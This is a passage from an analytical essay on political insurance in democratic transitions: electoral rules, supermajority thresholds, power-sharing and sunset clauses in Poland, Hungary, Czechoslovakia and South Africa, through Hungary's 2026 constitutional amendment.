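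Poland fits the insurance theory if the theory is that parties seek protection when they *believe* they are in danger, since a party expecting 55 percent of the vote should prefer majority voting. The case refutes the theory only if actual danger is supposed to be enough. This defence becomes circular if a party's refusal of insurance is the only evidence that it felt safe, but in Poland there is separate evidence of what people believed. Werblan and Gebethner belonged to the same side as the leaders who overruled them and had much the same interest in its survival. Unlike those leaders, they expected defeat, and they wanted a proportional rule.

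The communists had also secured other protection. Stanisław Ciosek, one of their negotiators, told Hayden that he had known they might lose the Senate but thought it unimportant compared with the reserved seats and a strong presidency, which they expected Jaruzelski to hold. Parties that think they are already protected have less reason to seek more protection. Even so, the case weakens the hope that self-interest will produce good protections, because the rulers in most danger may not know it.

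### Hungary in 1989 and Czechoslovakia in 1990

Lijphart (1992), in *Democratization and Constitutional Choices in Czecho-Slovakia, Hungary and Poland 1989-91*, compared the three countries' new electoral systems, which ranged from extremely proportional to moderately majoritarian. He found that Rokkan's ideas explained them best. Rokkan had attributed proportional representation to established parties' fear and to the need to keep ethnic and religious minorities inside the political system.

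Hungary had the least proportional system of the three. Its communists wanted single-member districts, where their local representatives were better known than their opponents, and hoped to turn a minority of the votes into a majority of the seats. The negotiators settled on a mixture of districts and party lists. Hollander (2017), in *Democratic Transition and Electoral Choice*, attributes the communists' confidence to their having entered the negotiations with broader support than their counterparts elsewhere, because the party had gradually drawn many critics into its ranks after the 1956 uprising. But they were too confident, and their successor, the Socialist Party, lost heavily in 1990, when it would have gained from a more proportional rule.

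Hollander argues more broadly that weak communist parties chose proportional representation and stronger ones chose majority voting. He counts Poland among the weak parties that chose a proportional system, but he confuses two elections. Poland's communists chose majority voting for the 1989 election, and the extremely proportional system came in 1991, after they had lost control of the government. The communists in Poland and Hungary in 1989, and in Estonia soon afterwards, all hoped that voters who disliked the party would still support familiar local figures.

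Czechoslovakia doesn't fit Hollander's model well either. In the model, the communists make the first offer and the opposition accepts it. Czechoslovakia's communists probably benefited from a proportional rule, but they had no power to demand one. Lijphart explains the choice mainly by the division between Czechs and Slovaks, and notes that Hungary, which relied least on proportionality, was also the most ethnically uniform of the three countries he compares. Charvát's explanation, that the new parties were insuring themselves against an unpredictable first election, works equally well. Three countries are too few for Lijphart's comparison to distinguish between these explanations.

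Boix also objects that Lijphart's use of Rokkan refers to politicians' expectations without specifying what shaped them. This matters a good deal in Eastern Europe, where the same kind of party could expect a majority one month and be fighting for survival the next.

### Who can change an electoral system

Electoral systems have usually lasted once party competition settled. Boix found that from the 1920s until the 1990s, major changes in established democracies were largely confined to countries with unsettled party systems. France changed its effective threshold seven times between 1875 and 1990, and Greece did so eleven times from 1926. Across the developed democracies, electoral rules tended to be least stable where voters switched parties most.

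This stability is puzzling if conservative parties accepted proportional representation only out of fear. Cusack and colleagues observe that for most of the following 80 or 90 years, centre and right parties together held more than half the seats in every country with proportional representation, yet almost none of these countries went back to majority voting. They attribute this to the economic cooperation that the system supported.

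A simpler explanation is that proportional representation makes its own repeal difficult. A large party that would gain from majority voting seldom has enough seats to change the law alone, so it needs the votes of smaller parties that majority voting would wipe out. The centre and right may have had a majority between them, but their several parties had conflicting interests in the electoral rule. In the 1990s, when Italy moved away from proportional representation and New Zealand adopted it, voters forced the change through referendums.

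Constitutional guarantees of proportional representation protect the principle better than the details. Benoit and Hayden (2004), in *Institutional change and persistence*, found that Polish parties changed the electoral rules before every election between 1989 and 2001. Each party's support for a proposal closely followed the number of seats it expected to gain, and this pattern grew more consistent as the parties gained experience. One of the changes helped the former communists return to power in 1993, although their opponents had dominated the parliament that passed it. Poland's 1997 constitution then required proportional elections to the Sejm, as South Africa's 1996 constitution had for its parliament. But the Polish constitution left district size and the minimum vote for winning seats to ordinary law, so a majority can still use these rules to exclude small parties.

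Hungary relied instead on its two-thirds rule for electoral laws, which offers less protection under majority voting than it appears to. By the cube rule, a party with 56 percent of a two-party vote would win two-thirds of the seats and could rewrite the electoral law alone. Hungary's mixed system eventually gave one party that power with an even smaller share of the vote.

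## Minority vetoes, guaranteed cabinet seats and expiry dates in South Africa

A two-thirds rule protects a party only if it and its allies hold more than a third of the seats. South Africa's National Party could not count on that after 1990, because whites made up little more than a tenth of the population. The party expected to lose a free election, so it was trading power for concessions more than insuring itself against an uncertain result. It sought a permanent veto but accepted guaranteed cabinet seats for a limited period.

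### Blocking, holding office and going to court

Constitutions give minorities a veto in two ways. Most set only the number of votes a decision needs. If a parliament of 400 needs a two-thirds majority to amend the constitution, an amendment takes 267 votes, so any 134 members can block it. Other constitutions give the veto to a named group, such as the members from one region, who can then block a decision even if every other member supports it.

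Guaranteed cabinet seats protect a minority less than a veto does. Ministers from a minority party hear about plans early and run their own departments, but their colleagues can outvote them. A right that courts enforce can stop a majority of any size, but only when judges find that the majority has breached it.

A party with a veto can use it to extract concessions as well as to protect itself, because it doesn't have to show that a decision would harm it. Suppose a law is worth 10 to the majority and leaves a minority worse off by 1, without breaching anyone's rights. A court would let the law through, and minority ministers would argue against it and lose. A minority with a veto could demand concessions worth up to 10 for its consent. If three minorities each lose 1 from the law, and each has a veto and holds out for 4, their demands total 12 and the law fails, although concessions worth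 2 to each of them would have left everyone better off.

### The deadlock of 1992

F. W. de Klerk, the last president of white-ruled South Africa, insisted for most of the talks that majority rule did not suit such a diverse country, according to The Independent on Sunday's *Mandela agrees to postponement of majority rule*. In 1991 his party proposed a collective presidency in which the leaders of the largest parties would decide by consensus, which would have given each of them a veto over the whole government. Southern Africa Report (1992), a magazine sympathetic to the liberation movement, objected that such "white vetos" would protect a small minority that owned most of the country's wealth.

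The first round of formal talks, the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA), broke down in May 1992 over the majority that an elected assembly would need to adopt a constitution. The ANC offered 70 percent for most of the text and 75 percent for the bill of rights. The National Party wanted the 75 percent threshold to cover more of the constitution, including the powers of the regions.

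The 1994 election showed how much those few percentage points mattered. In the 490-member assembly that wrote the final constitution, the ANC had 312 seats, the National Party had 99 and the Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party, had 48. Four small parties had the other 31.

| Majority required | Votes needed | ANC's shortfall | Could the small parties fill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 294 | none | not needed |
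| Two-thirds | 327 | 15 | yes |
| 70% | 343 | 31 | only if all four agreed |
| 75% | 368 | 56 | no |

A 70 percent threshold would have given the National Party a near-veto, since the ANC could have reached it without the National Party only by winning over Inkatha or all the small parties. The National Party turned that offer down, and the interim constitution of 1993 set the threshold at two-thirds. Rejecting the offer looks like a serious mistake, though nobody had these seat numbers in 1992. De Klerk had also just won a referendum of white voters by a wide margin, which probably encouraged him to hold out. And the ANC wanted a quick way around any deadlock in the assembly, which would have made a 70 percent rule less valuable to the National Party than it appears from the table.

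The ANC withdrew its offer within days. In June, attackers killed more than forty residents of Boipatong township, and the ANC accused the government of complicity and broke off the talks. South African History Online's *Negotiating an end to the deadlock* describes the two sides' positions over the next three months. De Klerk dropped his demands for extra minority seats in the Senate and for a 75 percent majority to change the structure of the regions. The ANC replied that he must give up every form of minority veto. In August, more than 90 percent of the workforce joined a general strike, and the new finance minister, Derek Keys, confirmed that the economy was in very serious trouble. On 26 September, De Klerk and Nelson Mandela signed a Record of Understanding. By then the National Party had accepted that an elected assembly would write the constitution, bound only by general principles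 agreed beforehand.

The National Party feared majority rule at least as much in September as it had in May, but strikes, violence and lost investment were hurting it more each month. This weakened its bargaining position, so it accepted less protection to reach a deal.

### Slovo's expiry date

Joe Slovo, the chairman of the South African Communist Party and a veteran of the ANC's armed struggle, proposed the compromise on power-sharing in a paper published in late 1992 on what the movement could safely concede. The journalist Norm Dixon (1992), in *Winning democracy in South Africa*, quotes its main proposal, a sunset clause providing for "compulsory power-sharing for a fixed number of years". Slovo also proposed honouring the contracts of existing civil servants, soldiers and police officers, or compensating them for retiring.

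Slovo was sure that the ANC and its allies would win a free election. But he expected the army, the police, the civil service and the economy to remain largely under the people who already ran them, with "enormous potential for destabilisation". We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* points out that the ANC also had no civil service of its own ready to take over. Slovo judged a compromise by whether it would permanently block the way to full democracy, and a clause with an expiry date would not.

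Suppose that sabotage by the old order would do the new government 100 units of harm, and that the risk without power-sharing is 20 percent in the first year and halves every year after that. The expected harm is then 20 units in the first year, 10 in the second and 1.25 in the fifth. If sharing power removes the risk but does the government 1 unit of harm a year, it is worth doing for five years but not for six. If it does 4 units of harm a year, it is worth doing for only three. Under a permanent guarantee, the government would keep bearing this harm long after the danger had passed.

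Pallo Jordan, another senior ANC figure, attacked both Slovo's premise and his remedy. He thought Slovo's approach had the movement seeking common ground with its enemy instead of confronting it, and that keeping the old regime's soldiers and officials in their posts would amount to the ANC "building its own funeral pyre". He argued that democrats' leniency had emboldened armies, and he expected power-sharing to increase the risk of sabotage. Slovo replied that he rejected permanent power-sharing, that minority parties would be unable to paralyse the cabinet, and that waiting was also dangerous because nobody could guarantee the ANC a stronger position in two years.

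South African History Online traces the idea of sunset clauses back to Mandela in December 1991, so Slovo did not invent it, but his reputation as a militant probably made it easier for the ANC to accept. The ANC leadership adopted a version of his paper in November 1992, and by early 1993 it had approved shared government for up to five years. Cyril Ramaphosa, the ANC's chief negotiator, told Time that this was "the proposal that will break the deadlock".

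An expiry date has a drawback for the minority, whose bargaining power comes mainly from the danger that persuades the majority to share power. If the guarantee works and that danger fades, the majority has little reason to renew the guarantee.

### What the interim constitution guaranteed

Negotiators finished the interim constitution in November 1993. *New S. African Charter Endorses Rights for All*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the final session began nine hours late while the ANC and the government settled their last differences in a six-point compromise. De Klerk gave up his demand that the cabinet take important decisions by a special majority, the last remnant of the veto he had originally sought.

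South Africa's interim constitution (Republic of South Africa 1993) instead guaranteed seats in the cabinet. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a share of the ministries, of which there could be up to 27. The quota for each ministry was the participating parties' combined seats divided by the number of ministries plus one. After the 1994 election, the ANC had 252 seats, the National Party 82 and Inkatha 43, for a total of 377. With 27 ministries, the quota was 377 divided by 28, or 13.46 seats, which entitled the ANC to 18 ministries, the National Party to six and Inkatha to three.

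Every party with at least 80 seats could also name a deputy president. If fewer than two parties reached 80, the two largest each named one, so the National Party, which won 82 seats, would have received the post even if it had fallen short. The ANC's Thabo Mbeki became first deputy president and De Klerk became second.

These offices gave their holders little power to block decisions. The president decided which ministries each party received, though the leader of a minority party could choose which of its members filled them. Under the constitution, the cabinet had to work in a "consensus-seeking spirit" but balance this against "the need for effective government". Even a two-thirds rule in the cabinet would not have given the National Party a reliable veto, because the ANC had exactly two-thirds of the members (20 of 30, counting the president and both deputies).

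Proportional representation did more to limit the ANC. The party won 62.65 percent of the vote and 63 percent of the seats, too few to write the constitution alone. Under majority voting, the same vote against a single united opponent would have given it about 330 of the 400 seats, according to the cube rule. But the ANC had proposed a proportional assembly itself in September 1992, so the National Party did not have to extract it as a concession. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the insurance theory, which predicts that the favourite will prefer majority voting. The ANC had other reasons to favour party lists, which gave its leaders control over candidates and avoided the need to draw constituencies on a map that apartheid had segregated.

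The interim constitution also protected property, but less firmly than many owners had hoped. The state could expropriate land for public purposes if it paid "just and equitable" compensation. Courts had to consider the land's market value, but also its current use, how the owner had acquired it and what the owner had invested in it. People who had lost land under racially discriminatory laws could claim it back. Officials largely kept their jobs and pensions. A closing passage promised amnesty for political crimes, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission later granted it case by case to applicants who fully disclosed what they had done.

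### Agreed principles and a court to enforce them

The two sides had also disagreed about who should write the final constitution. The National Party wanted the negotiators to write it before the election, while the two sides still had equal standing. The ANC wanted an elected assembly, which it expected to dominate. They agreed that the negotiators would adopt a list of Constitutional Principles, that the elected assembly would write the text, and that a new Constitutional Court would refuse to certify any text that broke the principles. No majority could amend the principles. The final list had 34, covering matters such as judicial independence, proportional representation, collective bargaining and the powers of provinces. The last, on self-determination, was added early in 1994 to persuade right-wing Afrikaners to take part in the election.

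This procedure protected the minority more firmly than its votes did. If the assembly could not reach two-thirds, a panel of experts would suggest amendments. If that failed, a simple majority could send a certified text to a referendum, where it needed 60 percent. If voters rejected it, a newly elected assembly could adopt a constitution with 60 percent of its members. The other parties' power to block would have shrunk with each failure, and the ANC's 1994 vote was already slightly above 60 percent. But the principles applied to all these routes.

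The Constitutional Assembly adopted its text in May 1996 by 421 votes to 2. In September the judges unanimously refused to certify it because, according to South African History Online, it broke the principles in eight respects. The Constitutional Assembly's *Certification Judgement Opinion* (1996), which advised the drafters on fixing the text, began with collective bargaining, a right the text gave to unions and employers' organisations but not to individual employers. The judges also objected that the bill of rights was too easy to amend and that the provinces had substantially less power than under the interim constitution.

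This tested the bargain, because the assembly had overwhelmingly approved the text and the ANC had governed for more than two years. But the test was mild. The Court's president, Arthur Chaskalson, wrote that the faults "should present no significant obstacle" to a text that complied, as the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Delays S. African Constitution* reported, and Mandela said he was sure the assembly could correct them. The ANC lost a few months and some clauses it could live without by obeying the Court. The judges had rejected complaints about the property clause, on which both sides had more to lose.

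The assembly passed a revised text on 11 October. Among other changes, it required six of the nine provinces, as well as two-thirds of the National Assembly, to approve any amendment to the bill of rights. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996) approved the revised text on 4 December. The provinces still had less power than before, but the judges no longer considered the reduction substantial.

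The principles stopped being binding once the Court approved the text. After that, nobody could challenge the constitution for breaking them, and later parliaments could amend it by following the ordinary amendment procedure. Ran Hirschl reads South Africa's new judicial power as hegemonic preservation, though Mandela had appointed all eleven judges who enforced the principles.

### The National Party leaves

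The principles required the final constitution to keep the shared cabinet until 1999. De Klerk wanted some form of joint decision-making after that date but did not get it. On 9 May 1996, the day after the assembly adopted its text, he announced that his party would leave the government, and it left at the end of June. Inkatha stayed, and the ANC still had a comfortable majority with 252 seats.

The National Party gave up its guaranteed ministries nearly three years early, which suggests it did not value them very highly. Its ministers shared the blame for decisions they couldn't block, and its voters wanted an opposition. Its vote still fell from 20 percent in 1994 to 7 percent in 1999, and in 2005 the renamed party disbanded, after its leader joined the ANC.

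The cabinet seats may still have done what Slovo wanted. De Klerk's party was in government while the army absorbed its former guerrilla opponents and the first integrated civil service took shape, and there was no coup. But the ANC had also protected soldiers' and officials' jobs, and the economy was recovering as sanctions ended, so one case is not enough to separate the effects of the three.

Proportional representation, judicial review, the bill of rights and the provinces all outlasted the National Party, which had bargained over them. None depended on the party's participation, whereas the cabinet guarantee lost its main beneficiary when De Klerk left the government. They also protected other parties, including some that the ANC might later need as partners and eventually the ANC itself.

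### Did the pact protect white wealth?

Many South Africans argue that the settlement transferred political office but left economic power where it was. The country's 2017 land audit found that white people, then about 8 percent of the population, owned 72 percent of individually owned farmland. On this view, the property clause made redistribution expensive, the job guarantees used up money that the new government needed, and the central bank's independence kept it from setting interest rates. The National Party got its policy insurance even though the power-sharing arrangement lapsed.

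Slovo answered that the alternative was a longer conflict, with no guarantee of better terms at the end. More than 3,000 people had died in political violence in 1992 alone. A second reply is that the property clause does not require the state to pay the full market price, and the final constitution adds that the public interest includes land reform. In 2017 a panel chaired by former president Kgalema Motlanthe found that having to pay compensation was not the most serious obstacle to land reform. The panel pointed to corruption, weak administration and a budget of less than 0.4 percent of national spending. In June 1996 the ANC also chose a programme of tight budgets that no clause required.

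The later history of the clause shows how hard it is to prove that a protection is holding a majority back. From 2004 to 2009 the ANC had more than two-thirds of the National Assembly, with 279 seats at the start, and governed all nine provinces. It could have rewritten the clause alone, but it did not try. By December 2021 it wanted to amend the clause so that the state could take some land without compensation, but it had only 230 seats. The amendment received 204 of the 267 votes it needed. The liberal Democratic Alliance (DA) voted against it as an attack on property, and the left-wing Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF) voted against it because it did not go far enough.

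The supermajority rule therefore probably protected the clause in 2021, but not in the years when the ANC could have met it. In those years the ANC's own reluctance protected property, and that reluctance may have owed more to worries about investment and food production than to the constitution. The criticism is strongest for the early years, when the promises to owners and officials helped set the government's priorities, and much weaker as an explanation for inequality three decades later. Parliament has also gone further through ordinary legislation, passing an act that allows expropriation without payment in limited circumstances. President Ramaphosa signed it in January 2025, and the DA challenged it in court while serving in his cabinet.

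### Sharing power without a guarantee

The DA was in the cabinet because the ANC had lost its majority in May 2024, winning 40 percent of the vote and 159 of the 400 seats. A majority electoral system might well have kept the ANC in office alone, since its opponents were badly divided, but under proportional representation it needed partners. It formed a coalition with the DA, Inkatha and several small parties, and called it a Government of National Unity, the name it had used in 1994.

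No rule entitled the ANC's partners in the 2024 coalition to a ministry, because under the final constitution the president chooses the cabinet. Yet the DA, with 87 seats, received six of 32 ministries, a share similar to the National Party's six of 27 with 82 seats. The DA's votes also mattered far more. The ANC kept its majority when the National Party left the government in 1996. Without the DA, the coalition would hold about 200 of the 400 seats, according to Global Rift's *The Fight Over Johannesburg Is Testing South Africa's Coalition* (2026), and a majority requires 201. A party that can bring down a government has more influence in it than a party with a guaranteed cabinet seat, but only while the government lacks another partner.

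In late 2026 the ANC was looking for partners other than the DA. At the local elections of 4 November, the DA won the most votes in Johannesburg, Tshwane and Ekurhuleni, the three big cities of the country's richest province. The ANC kept it out of power in all three by joining with the EFF, former president Jacob Zuma's MK party and ActionSA, a party founded by a former DA mayor. Mabasa (2026) reported in *Will the ANC dump the DA for a coalition of the Left?* that ANC leaders had decided to treat the DA as a last resort in the councils. They also ruled out a national stability pact with it, according to Haffajee (2026) in *ANC rules out national stability pact with DA*. The DA had offered to oppose any motion of no confidence in Ramaphosa for at least 18 months in return for cooperation in the cities.

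At the start of December the DA's leader, Geordin Hill-Lewis, raised the prospect of leaving the national government. Ramaphosa replied that "the ball is firmly in their court" (The Straits Times, *South Africa's Ramaphosa says ball is in DA's court*, 2026). The ANC's new alliances were already proving unreliable. Pilane (2026) reported in *EFF withdraws from Tshwane coalition, blaming ANC's attempt to 'control the city'* that the EFF left the Tshwane coalition on 4 December. By Global Rift's count, that coalition had 109 of 214 seats, one more than it needed, including the EFF's 13.

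These coalitions are fragile and some may collapse, but that doesn't mean the settlement of the 1990s is breaking down. The rules for elections and forming governments have held. When the ANC lost its majority, it accepted the result and sought other parties' votes in parliament.

### Czechoslovakia's permanent vetoes

Czechoslovakia had the kind of veto that the National Party wanted. It belonged to named groups and had no expiry date, and the constitution provided no referendum or panel of experts to get around it. The three-fifths rule let 31 Czech or 31 Slovak deputies in the upper house, about a tenth of parliament's 300 members, block a constitutional change or the election of a president. Budgets, taxes, some other sensitive laws and votes of confidence in the government needed a majority of all the Czech deputies and of all the Slovak deputies in that house, so 38 deputies from either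 group could block them by withholding their support.

The rule was meant to stop ten million Czechs from outvoting five million Slovaks. After 1989 it also prevented either nation from changing the federation without the other, though both wanted to change it. Czech politicians mostly wanted a federal government strong enough to carry out rapid market reforms. Many Slovak politicians wanted a looser union and slower reform, partly because unemployment in Slovakia was about three times as high. The parties negotiated for two years and never agreed on a new constitution.

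Czechoslovakia's June 1992 election gave each winner enough seats to block any constitutional change without another party's help. Václav Klaus's Civic Democrats and their allies won 37 of the 75 Czech seats in the upper house, and Vladimír Mečiar's Movement for a Democratic Slovakia won 33 of the 75 Slovak seats. In July, Slovak deputies blocked President Václav Havel's re-election. Within weeks, Klaus and Mečiar had agreed to divide the country.

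Czechoslovakia's federal veto made separation more likely by making deadlock so easy. A stalemate in South Africa's assembly would have led to a referendum and then to a lower majority requirement, but Czechoslovakia had no similar way to break one. Still, the veto did not create the disagreement, and it played no part in the failure of one of the most promising compromises, a draft treaty between the two republics that fell one vote short in the presidium of the Slovak parliament in February 1992. Without any veto, the Czech majority could have imposed its own constitution, and Slovakia might have left sooner and less peacefully.

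The two countries also differed in what each side could do if the talks failed. A minority with a veto can extract at most what the majority would lose by walking away. If keeping the union is worth 10 more to the Czechs than separation, Slovak leaders can win concessions worth up to 10. Once Klaus decided that a weak federation was worth no more to him than an independent Czech state, Mečiar could gain nothing by using his veto. The ANC could not respond to white demands by separating, because black and white South Africans lived in the same cities and depended on the same economy. It had to keep bargaining or go back to fighting.

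Polls in 1992 found that most people in both the Czech and Slovak republics opposed a split, but their leaders did not hold a referendum. Dissolving the federation required the same supermajority as reforming it, and deputies defeated an earlier bill that autumn. On 25 November the dissolution act needed 45 votes in each half of the upper house, and it received 45 in the Czech half and 46 in the Slovak half.

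## Supermajority rules and long appointments in Hungary and Poland

No party in Czechoslovakia could change the constitution alone, but in Hungary one party won that power in 2010 and its main rival won it in 2026, each with little more than half the vote. Both used it to rewrite rules that were supposed to be hard to change.

### What a two-thirds rule protects

A two-thirds amendment rule fully protects a minority until the government wins two-thirds of the seats, and gives it no protection after that. Hungary's parliament has 199 members, so amending the constitution takes 133 votes, and any 67 members can block an amendment. A party that fears defeat therefore needs to know how many votes it must get in the election to win 67 seats.

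Under a perfectly proportional rule, about a third of the vote would be enough to block a two-thirds majority. In Hungary's mixed system, the losing side usually needs more. Voters elect 106 members in single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 93 from national party lists. A party's list total also includes surplus votes from the districts it has won. If its candidate wins a district by 25,000 votes to 15,000, the party gets the seat and adds nearly 10,000 votes to its list total.

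In April 2026 Péter Magyar's new centre-right party, Tisza, won about 53 percent of the vote against 38 percent for Fidesz, the party of the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, according to Gizińska (2026), in *Elections in Hungary*. In the final count Tisza had 141 seats and Fidesz had 52. A proportional rule would have given them about 105 and 76, and Fidesz could have blocked any amendment. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that the result was almost a mirror image of the previous election, in 2022, when Fidesz was the winner. Six Hungarian elections have now given one party or coalition two-thirds of the seats:

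| Election | Winner | Share of list vote | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Socialists and Free Democrats | 53% | 72% |
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 71% |

The cube rule predicts that a party with 53 percent of the vote against a rival's 38 will win 73 percent of the seats the two parties win between them. Tisza won 141 of 193 seats, which is 73 percent. The match is partly luck, because the cube rule describes pure majority systems, but it shows roughly how little protection a two-thirds requirement offers in Hungary. Entrenchment helps the loser only if the winner's share of the two-party vote is between 50 percent and about 56 percent, the point at which the cube rule gives the winner two-thirds of the seats. Under proportional representation, the range would be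 50 to 67 percent.

### The settlement of 1989 and 1990

Hungary's round-table negotiators protected the constitutional court by having a committee with one member from each parliamentary party nominate the judges and requiring two-thirds of parliament to elect them. Many ordinary laws also needed a two-thirds majority, which alarmed the Hungarian Democratic Forum, the winner of the first free election in spring 1990. The Forum made a deal with the largest opposition party, the Free Democrats, who agreed to shorten the list of two-thirds laws. In return, a Free Democrat, Árpád Göncz, became president.

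During the 1990s, Hungary's Constitutional Court acted roughly as the insurance theory predicts. In 1992 it annulled a law that would have let prosecutors reopen political crimes of the communist era after the time limit had expired, which protected members of the party that had just lost power. The court also ruled against the communists' successors, the Socialists, after they returned to government, annulling parts of their austerity programme in 1995.

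Hungary's Socialists and Free Democrats had 72 percent of the seats after 1994 and could have written a new constitution on their own. Instead, they amended the old one in 1995 to require four-fifths of parliament to approve the procedure for drafting its replacement. Neither party had two-thirds of the seats without the other, and both had reason to think they might lose the next election. They tried and failed to agree on a text with the opposition in 1996, and they lost the election in 1998.

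The four-fifths rule was not itself entrenched, so two-thirds of parliament could repeal it. It therefore protected a minority no better than a two-thirds requirement would have. Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to repeal the rule in July 2010.

### What Fidesz entrenched

Fidesz started with the Constitutional Court. In 2010 it replaced the all-party nominating committee with one in which each party had members in proportion to its seats, so Fidesz could nominate and elect judges alone. When the judges annulled a retroactive 98 percent tax on severance pay that autumn, Fidesz removed most tax and budget laws from their jurisdiction. In 2011 it enlarged the court from 11 members to 15, and by 2013 it had chosen most of the judges. Electing a judge still required a two-thirds vote throughout, but that rule had forced parties to agree on candidates only while no party had two-thirds of the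 seats.

Hungary's parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, in April 2011 by 262 votes to 44, with most of the opposition boycotting the vote. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, describes the two main ways the Fundamental Law constrained later governments. It reserved about 35 areas for "cardinal laws", which only two-thirds of parliament can pass or change. These included matters that most countries leave to ordinary majorities, such as taxation and family policy. It also gave senior officials long terms, with twelve years for constitutional judges and nine for the heads of the supreme court (the Kúria) and of the office that administers the courts.

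A third device could have brought down a government by blocking its budget. A small Budget Council could veto the state budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not adopted one by the end of March. Fidesz's appointees held both powers when the party lost the 2026 election. If Tisza had won only a simple majority, it could not have changed much of the tax system and might have had to face another election within a year.

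### Was it insurance?

Fidesz clearly had a future defeat in mind. Orbán told an Austrian newspaper in 2011 that he wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments. A party with two-thirds of the seats gains little from a supermajority rule for tax laws until it loses that majority.

Political insurance limits the party that writes the rules as well as its rivals, but Fidesz gave up very little freedom of action while it had two-thirds of parliament. It had amended its own constitution fifteen times by April 2025. The long appointments fit Hirschl's theory of hegemonic preservation better than the insurance theory, because Fidesz chose the officials without the opposition and expected them to stay friendly to it.

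The supermajority rules constrained Fidesz itself for about three years. By-election defeats in early 2015 left it just short of two-thirds of the seats in parliament. In November 2016, its amendment against resettling migrants in Hungary received 131 votes, two fewer than it needed. That same month, it had to win the support of a small green party to fill four vacancies on the Constitutional Court. The 2018 election gave it exactly 133 seats again, restoring its two-thirds majority.

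To make its protections reliable, Fidesz would have had to accept a more proportional electoral system, which would have meant giving up far more. In 2014, a proportional rule would have given it about 90 seats, too few to govern alone, instead of 133. Fidesz's 2011 electoral law also abolished the second round of voting, which hurt the opposition as long as several parties divided its vote. In 2026, most opposition voters supported Tisza, so Tisza received the extra seats that the system gives the largest party. Like Poland's communists in 1989, Fidesz lost heavily under a rule it had chosen because it expected to win.

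The protections might have been much more useful to Fidesz if it had lost narrowly, though even that is uncertain. Before the 2022 election, Hungarian lawyers and opposition politicians were already debating whether a simple majority could lawfully set the Fundamental Law aside. Fidesz's opponents had neither negotiated nor agreed to the law's rules, and some were prepared to argue that they weren't bound by them.

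### The amendment of July 2026

On election night, Magyar asked President Tamás Sulyok to resign. A Fidesz-controlled parliament had elected Sulyok, a former president of the Constitutional Court, in 2024. In June the new parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past service, which barred Orbán from returning to the post. Sulyok asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could use an amendment to end an official's term early. Seven judges asked to withdraw because of conflicts of interest, and the court's president took the case off the agenda.

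The government published the 17th amendment on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session, as ABC News reported in *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). One sentence in the amendment ended President Sulyok's term on the day after the amendment took effect. Sulyok signed it, saying he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law. He had stepped down by 19 July, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026). Parliament elected his successor for a transitional term that will end when a new constitution takes effect or after five years at most.

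The amendment also restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, with immediate effect. Four of the fifteen judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt, lost their seats on 1 September, according to *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026). *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten* (Ancsy, 2026) reports that Fidesz counts five. Tisza shortened constitutional judges' terms to nine years and those of the two senior court officials to six. It also abolished the Budget Council's veto and removed areas such as taxation and state property from the list of cardinal laws.

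Other parts of the amendment constrain Tisza itself. The Constitutional Court can again review tax and budget laws, and its judges again elect their own president. The insurance theory would not predict this from a party with 71 percent of the seats, unless that party is already thinking about defeat. Pre-commitment is a more natural explanation, because the European Union had frozen about €18 billion in funds for Hungary, partly over the rule of law, and the new government needed to convince it that the courts would be independent. These constraints are also weaker than they might seem, because Tisza can amend the constitution again if the judges annul a law that is important to it.

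Tisza has not used all its power. Eleven of the judges kept their seats, and the amendment left the heads of the Kúria and the court administration in office unless judges start a procedure to remove them. Fidesz's appointments therefore retained some value, but this depended on Tisza's restraint, since no rule prevented it from removing everyone.

### Captured offices and due process

The government's opponents object to the method of removal as well as to its targets. In *Hungary*, Human Rights Watch (2026) accepted that the government had a mandate to reverse Fidesz's "arbitrary stacking" of institutions, but argued that "the ends do not justify the means". It said that the constitution already had an impeachment procedure and that five days were too few for the public to consider such large changes. It compared the new age limit to one from 2011, when Fidesz lowered the retirement age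 for ordinary judges to 62 and forced out many senior ones. The EU's Court of Justice found that change unlawful the following year.

Amnesty International's Hungarian branch considered Sulyok unworthy of his office but still called impeachment "better and fairer", according to Daily Maverick's *Hungary rights groups criticise legislation to oust president* (2026). *Questions adressed to the Venice Commission* (2026), from the president's office, Sándor Palace, sets out the procedure. A fifth of parliament must propose impeachment, two-thirds must vote by secret ballot to begin it, and the Constitutional Court then decides whether the president deliberately broke the law. Political disagreement is not a ground for removal. Sulyok argued that the amendment would make a fixed-term office dependent on the government's approval.

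The government answers that officials whom one party installed to protect itself cannot be removed fairly through institutions the same party controls. The *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation that had often challenged Fidesz in court, supports this argument. The Committee thought nobody could rely on the Constitutional Court to conduct an impeachment independently, and it noted that the proceedings had no time limit. Seven judges had asked to withdraw from Sulyok's earlier case, which makes the concern about independence more credible.

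The Committee also draws on an opinion about Polish judges that the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, adopted in March 2026. According to the opinion, officials have security of tenure to protect the rule of law, so a government may override it when it obstructs the restoration of the rule of law. To do so, the government must explain its reasons, consult widely, avoid disproportionate harm and choose successors independently. The Committee thought the government could justify removing Sulyok but had failed to, because its explanation was only a vague reference to lost public trust.

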